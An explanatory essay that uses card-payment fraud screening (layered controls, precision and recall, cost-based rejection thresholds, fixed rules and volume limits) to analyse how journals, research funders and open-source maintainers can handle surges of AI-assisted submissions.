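# What payment fraud operations teach about screening floods of machine-generated submissions

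## How card payments are screened and what editors, funders and maintainers now receive

Payment fraud screening means deciding whether to approve, refuse or review each attempted card payment. Banks, merchants and payment companies screen more payments than any staff could read, against criminals who change their methods when one stops working. Scientific journals, research funders and the maintainers of open-source software (software whose code anyone may read, reuse and offer changes to) also screen what strangers send them. Each has an *intake point*, where it receives unsolicited work and decides whether to examine it. Language models can now write a plausible paper, proposal or bug report in minutes, and many intake points receive more than their readers can get through.

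A *submitter* is the person or account that sends a submission, whoever or whatever wrote it. A *bad submission* is one that would not have been worth the reviewer's time, again regardless of who or what wrote it. The term covers a muddled bug report that a person typed by hand but not a correct one from a machine.

### One card payment, from checkout to settlement

Suppose a woman buys a pair of shoes for €80 from an online shop. She is the cardholder and the shop is the merchant. When she enters her card number, the shop sends a request to its acquirer, the bank that handles the merchant's card income. The acquirer passes the request to the card network, a company such as Visa that connects the banks and sets the rules they follow. The network passes it to the issuer, the bank that gave her the card. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns by the same route to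 the checkout page, usually within a couple of seconds.

No money has moved yet. The approval, called authorization, is closer to a promise than a payment, and the issuer sets €80 aside against her account. Once the shop claims the payment, typically when it ships the shoes, the issuer pays the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer credits the shop, less fees. This last step, called settlement, usually happens a day or more after checkout.

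A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it, and it usually takes the money back from the merchant. If a thief made the purchase, the merchant has often lost the goods too. *Payment fraud management*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, describes the ordinary case, in which the shop ships the goods and then faces a chargeback when the real cardholder notices. In Stripe's example, a mistaken approval comes to light six weeks after the purchase. Whoever screens the payment therefore has to guess at checkout whether it is fraudulent, long before anyone knows for sure.

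### The five layers of control

An issuer makes that guess in stages. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the free online Fraud Detection Handbook, divides the typical system into five layers, and the payment for the shoes would reach them in order.

The terminal first runs conventional checks against the issuer's server: whether the PIN is right (for chip cards), how many attempts the user has made, whether the card is active, whether the balance covers the purchase and whether the purchase exceeds a spending limit. It has a few milliseconds to run them, and it refuses any payment that fails one.

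Blocking rules come next, also within milliseconds. These are if-then conditions that investigators write by hand. The Handbook gives the example of a rule that denies any internet purchase made through an unsecured website. At this stage the rules use only the information in the payment request, not the cardholder's history. A payment that matches a rule is refused, but the card keeps working. Because no person sees the case before the refusal, the Handbook says blocking rules should be very precise as well as quick.

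The issuer authorizes any payment that passes the blocking rules, so the next two layers work on payments that have already been approved. The system then adds context, such as the cardholder's average spending, the number of purchases that day and where the earlier ones happened. Scoring rules use this information to give the payment a score. In one of the Handbook's examples, a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent gets a score of 0.95. Investigators write these rules too and choose the scores, so the rules are subjective and catch only the kinds of fraud that somebody has already noticed.

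The fourth layer is the data-driven model, a statistical model trained on past payments labeled genuine or fraudulent. It estimates the probability of fraud from many features at once. It can pick up patterns that no investigator has thought of, but investigators can't read or edit it as they can a rule. Both kinds of scoring run in what the Handbook calls near real time. They come too late to refuse the current payment, but they can lead to a block on the card before the thief uses it again.

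Investigators are the last layer and the only one that needs a human for each case. They work without the checkout's deadline. They open alerts in a case-management tool, phone cardholders, mark each payment as genuine or fraudulent, and return those labels to the system. They can check only a few alerts a day, and if too many are false they may ignore the rest, so the Handbook makes precise alerts the model's primary goal. Some recent systems bypass investigators for the riskiest cases and text the cardholder to ask whether she made the purchase.

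The first four layers thus run automatically, although people wrote the rules in two of them. Other firms arrange the same parts differently. Stripe's merchants can use a risk score to block a payment, or they can approve it and review the order before shipping the goods. Stripe's guide also recommends automating the clear cases and having people review the ambiguous ones, because a review queue that can handle a few hundred suspicious payments a week becomes a backlog as the business grows.

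### Base rate, precision and recall

Three quantities describe how well any such screen works. The *base rate* is the share of incoming cases that are bad. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are bad, and *recall* is the share of bad cases that the screen flags. The counts below are invented and assume 100,000 payments, of which one in a thousand is fraudulent, and a screen that flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the genuine ones.

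| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a screen that has 80% recall and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments would raise 1,079 alerts per 100,000 payments. Only 80 of those alerts would be frauds, a precision of about 7%. An investigator would phone about thirteen cardholders for each fraud she found, because fraud is so rare that even a 1% error rate on genuine payments produces most of the alerts.

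Some intake points have the opposite problem, in that most of what they receive is bad. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the security reports it received in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. If the base rate is 95%, the same imaginary screen run over 2,000 reports flags 1,520 of the 1,900 bad ones and only one good one, so its precision is almost perfect. But 380 bad reports still reach the maintainer along with 99 good ones, so about four-fifths of what he has to read is bad. At such a high base rate, the amount of reading left depends mainly on recall.

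### Journals

An editor, or someone on the editorial staff, reads a new manuscript briefly and decides whether it deserves a full review. If it doesn't, the editor returns it immediately, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor invites referees, experts in the subject who usually work unpaid, and makes a decision after receiving their reports. Preprint servers post papers without waiting for referees and apply much lighter checks, but Jones (2026) reported in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that arXiv, the largest of these servers, had recently capped individual submissions.

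The broadest recent count of manuscripts comes from ScholarOne, a submission system that many journals use. Its owner, Silverchair, says its products processed 3.86 million manuscript submissions in 2025. Josh Dahl, who manages ScholarOne, wrote in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) that its journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The increase the year before was 17%.

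Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, against 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. The small journals' increase is modest in absolute terms, since 81% of 14 manuscripts is about 11, while 20% of 1,500 is 300. Part of the 81% may also be a statistical artefact, because the groups are based on 2025 counts, and a journal that happened to have a thin quarter that year would tend to recover in 2026 even without AI. Even so, 11 extra manuscripts can be a lot for a journal with a part-time editor and a volunteer board, and Dahl worries that growth has been fastest at the journals with the least support.

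Dahl also uses desk rejections as a rough proxy for quality. They grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025 while all decisions on submissions grew by 43%, and the number of desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49. Those figures imply that acceptances rose by only about 17%. More bad manuscripts would produce this pattern, but so would editors who became stricter because they had no more referees to send papers to. Dahl says the data can't separate ordinary growth in research from low-effort papers written with AI.

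Reviewers are harder to recruit than they used to be. Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to obtain one review, compared with 2.3 in 2018, according to Silverchair's *Future of Peer Review Report* (2026). The pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025, so the shortage is due more to reviewers' lack of time or willingness than to a lack of reviewers.

### Research funders

A funder announces a competition with a deadline and a budget. Its staff check that applicants are eligible, experts score the proposals, and a panel ranks them and recommends awards until the money runs out. The panel has to turn down good proposals whenever they outnumber the awards, whereas a journal can in principle accept every good paper it gets.

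Applications to three European funding competitions have risen quickly. The European Research Council (ERC) funds basic research across the EU, with Starting Grants for early-career researchers and Advanced Grants for established ones. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie (Marie Curie) fellowships pay for postdoctoral work. The latest Starting Grant and fellowship counts come from The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). The earlier Starting Grant counts come from the ERC, and the earlier fellowship counts come from Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions' *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). The Advanced Grant figures come from the ERC (2026), with the middle one calculated from its growth rate.

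| Competition | Two rounds ago | Last round | Latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC Starting Grants | 3,928 | 4,807 | 7,710 |
| ERC Advanced Grants | 2,534 | about 3,330 | 3,458 |
| Marie Curie postdoctoral fellowships | 10,360 | 17,066 | 21,627 |

Applications for European Research Council (ERC) Starting Grants have nearly doubled in two rounds. The ERC could fund 8.8% of applications in the previous round. This time it expects to make 373 awards, a success rate of 4.8%. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports that some panels now face more than 250 proposals, up from 50 to 150 previously. The ERC has dropped its requirement that panels discuss every project in depth.

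AI is only one possible cause. The ERC's Starting Grant, previously limited to researchers two to seven years past their doctorate, is now open for up to ten years after it, and this change alone brought in thousands more researchers. Cuts to national budgets have also pushed people, including some from the United States, to seek European funding. The success rate fell partly because the budget for the round shrank from €705 million to €594 million. Applications for Advanced Grants rose by about 31% in one year but by only 3.9% in the next, which is hard to explain by AI alone, since proposals surely kept getting easier to write.

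British figures also need careful reading. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, counted 24,172 applications in the financial year 2025–26, up 35% from 17,925 in 2019–20. But it assessed only 19,082 for funding in 2025–26, roughly a third fewer than two years before, during a period when it had paused some competitions. The number of applications a funder receives depends heavily on how many competitions it runs. The fall in UKRI's award rate, from 27% in 2023–24 to 19%, reflects a decision to commit less money up front as well as any pressure from applicants. Still, in *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*, UKRI described volumes in some competitions as very high and gave generative AI as one reason for overhauling how it assesses proposals.

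The widest comparison covers 12 funders that work with the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), a body that studies how research is funded and run. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, with most of the growth in the final year. Increases ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for Marie Curie. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who did the analysis, think AI played a significant part, and Wilsdon points out that the rise came soon after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. But Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) quotes them as saying it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" the link. The ERC can't say how much of its own increase came from machine-written applications.

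Researchers have measured a related quantity, the amount of machine-modified wording in proposals. In *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), Qian, Wen and colleagues had an OpenAI model rewrite American grant abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They used the differences in word frequency between the two versions to estimate what share of the sentences in later abstracts a language model had altered. The share was flat until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts clustered either near zero or at around 10–15% of sentences. The study covered 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 published awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), but the confidential proposals came from only two universities.

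The measure probably underestimates AI use in recent proposals, because the team built it using GPT-3.5, an old model, and newer models may phrase things differently. A larger problem is that scientists who would have applied anyway raise the measured share when they use a chatbot to tidy their abstracts, even though they add no applications. AI's contribution to the growth in applications could therefore be large or fairly small.

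### Open-source maintainers

Open-source projects receive pull requests and security reports. A pull request is a proposed change to the code. A maintainer reads it, perhaps asks for corrections, and merges it into the project or declines it. A security report describes a flaw that an attacker might exploit, and the maintainers normally work with the submitter to confirm the problem and write a fix. Most maintainers are volunteers.

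The best available numbers on security reports are estimates that Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, gave Axios in early 2026. A popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once. Each report takes a maintainer two to eight hours, so a popular project used to need 4 to 24 hours of work a week, while a batch of 100 reports would occupy a full-time worker for five to twenty weeks. Robinson added that many submitters now lack the knowledge to answer follow-up questions, which undermines a procedure that relies on submitters and maintainers working out the problem together.

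The evidence on pull requests is thinner. *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes exhaustion and lost morale among the maintainers of Godot, a free video game engine, and attributes them to a surge of low-quality pull requests, often written by language models. The entry gives no count, so the evidence is maintainers' testimony and can't be compared with the growth rates for journals and grants.

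### Cheap to send, slow to read

All three have the same cause, which is that submissions now take much less effort to produce. "The marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero," Rees told a webinar of European universities, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026). He was speaking of AI agents, which can write and submit a proposal with little human involvement, but the same applies to manuscripts and bug reports. The effort of writing used to act as an unofficial filter, because few people would spend weeks on a proposal they thought hopeless. Reviewing has not become similarly easier. A security report still takes two to eight hours to review, and referees are harder to recruit than in 2018.

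Card fraud has long had this imbalance. Criminals with lists of stolen card numbers run dozens or hundreds of tiny purchases through one checkout to learn which cards still work, a practice that Stripe calls card testing, and each attempt costs them almost nothing. The card industry could automate its response because a payment, unlike a manuscript, arrives as a few structured facts that software can check in milliseconds. In the Handbook's terms, the traditional intake point has a thin first layer of checks on format and eligibility, after which submissions go almost directly to the investigators.

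Some of the submissions now arriving are good, but even good submissions are hard to handle in large numbers. Among the RoRI funders, 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. ChatGPT was released four years after that baseline, so part of the improvement may have nothing to do with AI. Reviewers who judge a proposal by its text may also be rewarding polish. Rees similarly argues that AI improves the weakest proposals without improving the best, which makes excellent ideas harder to tell from adequate ones.

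Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same investigator at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Proposals with high AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement. Funded NIH projects with more AI involvement also produced about 5% more publications, though with no clear gain in highly cited ones. Neither link appeared at the National Science Foundation. At both agencies, proposals with more AI wording were more similar to what the agency had recently funded. The researchers stress that these are correlations, but the NIH results are hard to reconcile with the idea that machine-assisted proposals are mostly junk.

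In software the case is clearer, because a maintainer can verify a flaw. A security company called Aisle used its AI agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Early testing of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model from the start of 2026, found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries, and stronger models have followed. Every genuine report is worth having, but it takes a maintainer more time than a bogus one because somebody has to write the fix.

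Funders face a similar difficulty. If the ERC's proposals resembled those in the RoRI sample, a perfect screen for proposals below the quality threshold would cut the latest Starting Grant round from 7,710 applications to about 7,300, competing for 373 grants.

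## Deciding what to screen for and what each mistake costs

A team has to decide what to screen for before it writes a rule or trains a model. Card fraud teams have settled on a narrow target. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about Stripe's fraud screening, Manapat defined it as whether a payment will end in a chargeback for fraud. A chargeback has a date and an amount, and it arrives whether or not anyone looks for it. Chargebacks are an imperfect measure of fraud, since some cardholders dispute purchases they made themselves, but fraud teams accept this because they can count chargebacks. Merchants surveyed for the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) attributed an average of 17% of their fraud disputes to such cases.

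The target also doesn't depend on whether a person or software placed the order, as long as the cardholder wanted the shoes. In the same survey, 19% of merchants were ready to accept payments that an AI assistant makes on a customer's behalf, and another 63% were planning or building support for them.

### Three possible targets

Editors, funders and maintainers have no chargeback to predict, so they have to choose another target. They could screen for submissions that AI wrote, that the submitter did not check, or that are not worth reviewing.

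| Target | Catches | Misses | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | Machine-written junk | Bad work written by hand | Good work by people who write with AI |
| The submitter did not check it | Invented references, flaws that don't exist | Carefully checked work of no interest | Good work with a careless slip in it |
| It is not worth review | Any bad submission, in principle | Bad work that looks promising | Unfamiliar work that the screener misjudges |

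There is a reasonable case for screening on AI authorship. Software can estimate whether AI wrote a submission before anyone reads it, and in some settings AI writing is associated with poor work. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector over the abstracts of first submissions to the management journal Organization Science. Submissions had risen by 42% since the release of ChatGPT, and AI-written ones accounted for nearly all of the rise. Editors desk-rejected 70% of the manuscripts that scored above 70% on the detector, against 44% of those that scored below 15%, probably without realizing which group a manuscript was in. A ban on AI writing might also restore some of the effort that used to deter people from sending hopeless work.

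But in the same data, a ban would have caught few of the bad submissions. The journal received 4,715 manuscripts after ChatGPT's release, and 473 of them scored above 70%. Editors desk-rejected 2,240 manuscripts in all, including 329 of those 473, and 1,204 of the 2,240 had little or no AI text. If we treat desk rejection as the sign of a bad submission, a rule that refused every manuscript scoring above 70% would have had a precision of 70% and a recall of 15%. It would also have turned away 144 manuscripts that editors sent to referees, 15 of which earned an invitation to revise. Lowering the cutoff to 30% would have raised recall to 33%, but the rule would then have refused 454 manuscripts that went to referees.

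The link with quality is also shakier than it looks. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, the ones with more AI text no longer did significantly worse, although the ones that were harder to read still did. The detector may be picking up which authors lean on AI, more than anything AI does to a given paper. And it measures only wording. The editorial that reports these results scored 8.8%, which counts as human, even though its authors had used AI to write code, outline sections and find better phrasing. (How far anyone can trust a detector's verdict on a single text is a separate problem.)

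At curl, AI authorship no longer distinguishes valid security reports from invalid ones. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that almost every report now involved AI, yet 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as in 2024 and about three times his estimate for 2025. By April 2026, a ban on AI-written reports would have rejected nearly all the valid ones, though it would have looked sensible in 2025. It's hard to say what caused the change, because the tools improved around the time curl stopped paying rewards for reports. According to the Linux news site LWN, curl also added a question about AI use to its form, but submitters answered honestly for only three or four reports before they stopped admitting to it.

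Screening for unchecked work is fairer, since anyone can avoid the penalty by reading what they send, and arXiv already penalizes authors for unchecked AI output. But a screener can only infer that work went unchecked from traces such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or a bug report about a function that the program doesn't contain. Those traces are strong evidence, though screening for them won't catch a paper that nobody needs if the submitter has verified every reference.

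Whether a submission is worth review is the best target of the three because it is what intake screening is meant to determine, but it is also the hardest to observe. A security inbox has the closest equivalent to a chargeback, because a maintainer can usually establish whether a flaw is real. A journal has only its editors' opinions, and a model trained on those will reproduce the editors' habits, including any prejudice. At Organization Science, author teams working entirely outside the main English-speaking countries had a desk rejection rate 32 percentage points higher than other teams, even after Gartenberg and colleagues controlled for readability and AI text. Topic and method may explain some of that gap, and prejudice may explain some of it.

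AI wording and careless errors are still useful as evidence. An invented reference makes it more likely that a paper is bad, and heavy AI wording may too at some journals, for as long as the correlation lasts. The screener uses either one to estimate the probability that the submission isn't worth review, then decides how high that probability must be before she turns the submission away.

### The threshold for rejecting

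A screen can accept a bad case, at a loss L, or reject a good one, at a loss M. In card payments the second mistake is called a *false decline*, a genuine payment refused. For submissions, call it a *wrongful rejection*. If p is the probability that a case is bad, accepting it loses pL on average and rejecting it loses (1 − p)M. Rejection is the cheaper choice when

pL > (1 − p)M

and solving for p gives the threshold above which to reject:

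p* = M / (M + L)

Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and noted that the losses don't have to be money. They could be hours, for example.

Suppose a shop receives a $100 order for goods that cost it $80. A genuine sale earns $20, so M is $20. If the order is fraudulent, the shop loses the goods and pays a $15 dispute fee, so L is $95. The threshold is 20/115, or about 17%. The shop should therefore refuse an order that has a 20% chance of being fraudulent, even though it is four times as likely to be genuine as fraudulent.

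Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the decision-maker's position before the decision. Refusing the order leaves the shop where it was. Approving it leaves the shop $20 better off if the buyer is genuine and $95 worse off if not, so L is $95. It would be easy to add the $100 chargeback to the $15 fee and put L at $115, which would lower the threshold to 15%. Elkan warns about this kind of mistake, which here counts as a loss $20 of profit that the shop could not have made from a thief.

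The threshold also falls as the payment gets larger. In Elkan's example, a bank earns 2% on a genuine payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

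M is usually larger than the margin on one sale. Signifyd, which sells fraud screening, found that 27% of loyal customers never returned to a shop after a false decline. If the buyer of the $100 order would otherwise have placed five more like it, a 27% chance of losing her adds $27 to M, and the threshold rises from 17% to 33%. This one assumption about future orders nearly doubles the threshold, so a fraud team should probably spend as much effort on estimating M as on improving its scores.

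Statistical measures of accuracy are a poor substitute for this arithmetic. In *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud*, Showalter and Wu (2019) tested five kinds of fraud model on 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. They found no correlation between the money a model saved and its F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall. The data came from two days at one European bank, and the study counted only the time needed to correct false alarms as their cost, not the loss of customers. Still, a team that picks a model by its F1 score may not get the one that saves the most money.

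### When a human look is worth its cost

There is a third option, which is to have a person look at the case first. Suppose that a look costs c and always gives the right answer. Looking is cheaper than accepting unseen when c < pL, so when p is above c/L. It is cheaper than rejecting unseen when c < (1 − p)M, so when p is below 1 − c/M. A case deserves a look if its probability of being bad lies between those limits:

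c/L < p < 1 − c/M

If it costs $4 for an analyst to review the $100 order, the band where a review is worthwhile runs from about a 4% to an 80% chance of fraud. The shop should approve anything below the band and refuse anything above it without a review. Only about one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, so most fall far below 4%, which is why card companies can leave nearly all of them to software. The band shrinks as reviews get more expensive, and in this example it disappears once a review costs more than about $16.50.

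An invented journal receives 1,000 submissions a month, 300 of them bad. A bad manuscript that goes to full review wastes 6 hours of editors' and referees' time, so L is 6 hours. M is 12 hours, meaning the editors would rather give up 12 hours of reading than lose one good paper. A *first look* is a short human check that decides whether a submission goes to full review. Each one takes 10 minutes, and the staff have 100 hours a month for them.

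Without first looks, a journal should reject a manuscript only if its chance of being bad is above 12/18, or 67%. The average manuscript has a 30% chance, so a journal that knew nothing else about its submissions should send them all to full review, even though it would waste 1,800 hours a month on the bad ones. If ten-minute first looks are possible, they are worthwhile for any manuscript with a chance of being bad between 2.8% and 98.6%. Even at 95%, a first look takes less time than the average loss from rejecting the manuscript unseen, which is 5% of 12 hours, or 36 minutes.

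Nearly every manuscript is therefore worth a look, but looking at all 1,000 would take 167 hours. The journal has 100 hours, enough for 600 manuscripts, so it will have to decide on some of the others without looking at them.

The band depends heavily on the assumption that the first look is always right. If it misjudged one manuscript in ten, good or bad, the band would narrow to between 21% and 93%. The upper limit barely changes, but the lower one rises a long way because, when most submissions are good, the reader will wrongly reject some of them, and each wrong rejection counts as a loss of 12 hours. A journal with unreliable first readers does better to send its most promising submissions straight to referees.

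### Why fraud teams accept some fraud

A shop that approves orders with up to a 17% risk of fraud knows that it will sometimes ship goods to thieves. McKenzie, in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, argues that it should treat those losses as a business expense, like rent or advertising. A shop could eliminate payment fraud by trusting nobody. McKenzie imagines one that requires a firm handshake before each sale. This would keep out distant fraud gangs, but also every honest customer who lives too far away to visit.

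How much fraud to accept depends mainly on the profit margin. McKenzie observes that sellers of software and games, whose margins are often above 90%, accept far more fraud than sellers of phones and consoles, and the threshold formula gives the same result. On a $100 order with a $90 margin and the same $15 fee, M is $90 and L is $25, so the seller should approve any order with up to a 78% chance of fraud. With a $5 margin, the threshold is about 4%.

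Stricter screening causes more false declines, but estimates of how often they happen vary widely. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that its screening product wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. With fraud at about one payment in a thousand, that is roughly one genuine payment blocked for every fraudulent one attempted. Signifyd puts false declines at 1.51% of orders. In the Merchant Risk Council survey of 1,278 people who handle payments and fraud for online merchants, 65% of those asked about it estimated their false-positive rate at between 2% and 10%. The upper end of that range is hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that merchants reject an average of 5.2% of orders on suspicion of fraud. Some respondents may have estimated the share of rejected orders that were genuine.

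One reason for the disagreement is that refused customers often leave, and Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* points out that businesses don't always know why someone abandoned a purchase. Another is that companies selling fraud screening benefit from high estimates. Signifyd cites a projection that false declines will cost online merchants $231 billion in 2026, about seven times the $33.4 billion that Stripe gives for all card fraud losses in 2024. But the $231 billion is lost revenue, not lost profit, and some of those shoppers will have bought the same thing elsewhere. False declines could well cost more than fraud, though probably not seven times as much.

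Strict screening doesn't remove all fraud either. Merchants in the Merchant Risk Council survey found that 3.5% of the orders they had accepted were fraudulent, up from 3.0% a year earlier. Fraud teams don't try to stop every bad order, even though they have much better data than an editor who wants to keep every bad manuscript from referees.

### Journals, funders and security inboxes

L is easiest to see at a journal, where it consists of editors' and referees' hours. Organization Science went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 senior editors to about 60 to cope with its extra submissions, and some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. M is smaller than authors tend to feel, at least for science as a whole, because a good paper that one journal rejects can go to another, so the harm is mostly delay.

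If the screen comes before the panel, a funder's L is also reviewing time, because a bad proposal that gets past the screen wastes the experts' hours but is unlikely to win a grant. The funder's M is low. If the ERC wrongly turned away one good Starting Grant application, it would still make 373 awards, and the money would go to another project that was probably almost as good. The applicant loses much more. She may have to wait a year for the next round, and by then she may have passed the limit of ten years after the doctorate.

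M, the loss from dismissing a real report, varies most in security inboxes. A bogus report takes a maintainer two to eight hours, on Robinson's estimate, while dismissing a real one could leave a hole in software that millions of people use. Most holes are less serious. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years was of low or medium severity, and that the last severe one dates from October 2023. If L is 5 hours and 15% of reports are real, a maintainer with no other information should read every report as long as missing a real vulnerability is worse than losing about 28 hours. When only 5% were real, as in 2025, the threshold was 95 hours.

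AI has both lowered and raised M here. Stenberg notes in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl now receives very detailed duplicates, so if a maintainer wrongly dismisses a report, someone else may well send the same finding soon afterward. But he also expects attackers to find these flaws with the same tools, which makes each week of delay more dangerous. The danger from attackers probably outweighs the benefit of duplicates only when the flaw is serious.

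### Who pays when the rejected party is a newcomer

Shops are warier of people they don't know. McKenzie explains that they want customers to open accounts partly because a purchase history lets them focus their screening on first-time buyers, who are riskier than customers of several years. But a shop also wants new customers, and it loses the sale when it refuses a good one. It therefore bears part of M itself, which gives it a reason not to be too strict with newcomers.

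A journal with more good papers than it can publish has much less reason to be cautious about rejecting them. It loses little when it wrongly rejects a newcomer, who loses months and perhaps a job. If the invented journal counted only its own loss and put M at 1 hour instead of 12, its threshold for rejecting without a look would fall from 67% to 14%. With a base rate of 30%, it would then reject an average manuscript unread, solely because it had stopped counting the author's losses.

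A screen for AI writing is also most likely to flag newcomers. Gartenberg and colleagues found that authors new to the field and teams outside the main English-speaking countries were the most likely to write with AI, and that using it didn't help them get published. Established authors can more easily do without AI, and an editor who recognizes their names may give them the benefit of the doubt.

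McKenzie sees a role for regulation where companies are free to take risks at other people's expense, as with identity theft. Similarly, a journal that wrongly rejects a paper harms its authors, and a maintainer who dismisses a real flaw harms the software's users. But L falls on other people too, since most referees are unpaid and an editor who sends everything out for review to be fair to newcomers takes up their time. An intake point that wants to treat both groups fairly has to include their losses as well as its own when it estimates M and L, and it has to ask them about those losses because they don't appear in its accounts.

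## Writing fixed rules and volume limits

A *fixed rule* blocks, allows or diverts a case without scoring it. An issuer's blocking rules are one example. People running an overloaded intake point often try a fixed rule first because someone can write one in an afternoon. Checking whether the rule does more good than harm takes longer, and fraud teams have a routine for that.

### How a fraud team makes a rule

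Suppose an analyst at an online shop reviews a quarter's chargebacks and notices a cluster of orders from accounts less than a day old, all sent to freight-forwarding warehouses, which receive parcels and send them on abroad. She writes a rule that blocks any order from an account under 24 hours old to a known forwarding warehouse.

Before the rule goes live, she tests it on a quarter's worth of past orders. In this invented example it matches 400 orders of about $100 each, 120 of them fraudulent and 280 genuine, so its precision is 30%. With the costs used earlier for a $100 order, each fraud stopped saves $95 and each genuine order refused loses $20. The rule would have saved the shop

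120 × $95 − 280 × $20 = $5,800

But if refusing a genuine customer also puts her future orders at risk, the loss is $47 rather than $20, and the same rule costs the shop $1,760. The analyst can narrow the rule by adding a third condition, express delivery. It then matches 150 orders, 90 of them fraudulent. The narrower rule misses 30 frauds that the broad one caught, but it saves $5,730 even at a loss of $47 per genuine customer refused.

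She shouldn't test the rule on the most recent weeks, because many of their chargebacks haven't arrived yet. She also shouldn't test it only on the quarter in which she spotted the pattern, because a condition written to fit one cluster of frauds will look good on that cluster.

Many teams then run a new rule silently for a while, recording which orders it would have blocked but letting them through. Once the rule is live, the team loses its best evidence, because a blocked order can't produce a chargeback. The analyst can still watch how often the rule matches and how many blocked customers complain. If matches suddenly triple, the cause may be a wave of fraud or a promotion that brought in many new customers.

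The last step is to retire the rule, and teams often skip it. Suppose the thieves move to other addresses. The rule still blocks 60 genuine orders a quarter and now stops no fraud, so it costs the shop $2,820 a quarter. The shop can't see this in its chargeback figures, which look the same whether the rule is stopping thieves or only customers. Whoever removes the rule also risks being blamed if fraud follows, and nobody counts the customers who gave up after the rule blocked them.

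Old rules therefore pile up. If a shop has 200 rules and each wrongly blocks 0.02% of genuine orders, together they could block up to 4%, depending on how much they overlap. A sensible precaution is to give every rule an owner and an expiry date, so that somebody has to retest it to keep it.

### Lists, limits and why rules survive

The simplest rules are lists. A block list rejects any payment that uses a listed card, device, email address or delivery address. Entries become outdated as banks replace stolen cards and new tenants move into listed addresses. An allow list exempts trusted customers from some or all checks. It prevents many false declines, but a thief who takes over a trusted account gets the exemption too.

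A *volume limit*, which fraud teams call a velocity rule, caps how many attempts one card, device, account or person may make in a period. The team has to decide what counts as an attempt and what to count it against. A thief testing stolen cards may try each one only once, so a cap per card would never stop him, but a cap per device might stop him within a minute. Limits work best when they count against something that is expensive for the opponent to replace.

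Machine learning hasn't made fixed rules and volume limits obsolete. An analyst can write a rule to block a new attack the day she sees it, whereas a model may need weeks of labeled examples to recognize the pattern. Rules also let a company control cases it doesn't want to leave to probability, such as payments the law forbids. And they are easier to explain and check than a model's score of 0.83, because a support agent can tell a customer "You have tried six cards in an hour" and the customer can verify it.

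Another advantage of volume limits is that editors and maintainers can enforce them just by counting submissions, without knowing which ones are bad.

### arXiv's rule on reviews and its cap on submissions

arXiv tried a rule about content before it capped everyone. In autumn 2025 it began requiring proof of successful peer review for computer science review articles, which survey other people's research, and for position papers, which argue for a view. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, 404 Media reported, and blamed language models for making them easy to produce. According to The Decoder, neither type had ever been on arXiv's list of accepted content, though moderators had let some in at their discretion.

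The rule is good in that a moderator can apply it quickly and an author can understand it. But it relies on journals and conferences to do the screening, and their referees are scarce too. A good survey may now reach arXiv months late. The rule also didn't cover ordinary research papers, which kept coming. In the following months, arXiv began asking new authors for an endorsement from an established author and announced one-year bans for unchecked AI output.

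*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement, reports the counts that led to the cap. Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, an average growth of about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. Submissions in cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the other categories roughly doubled.

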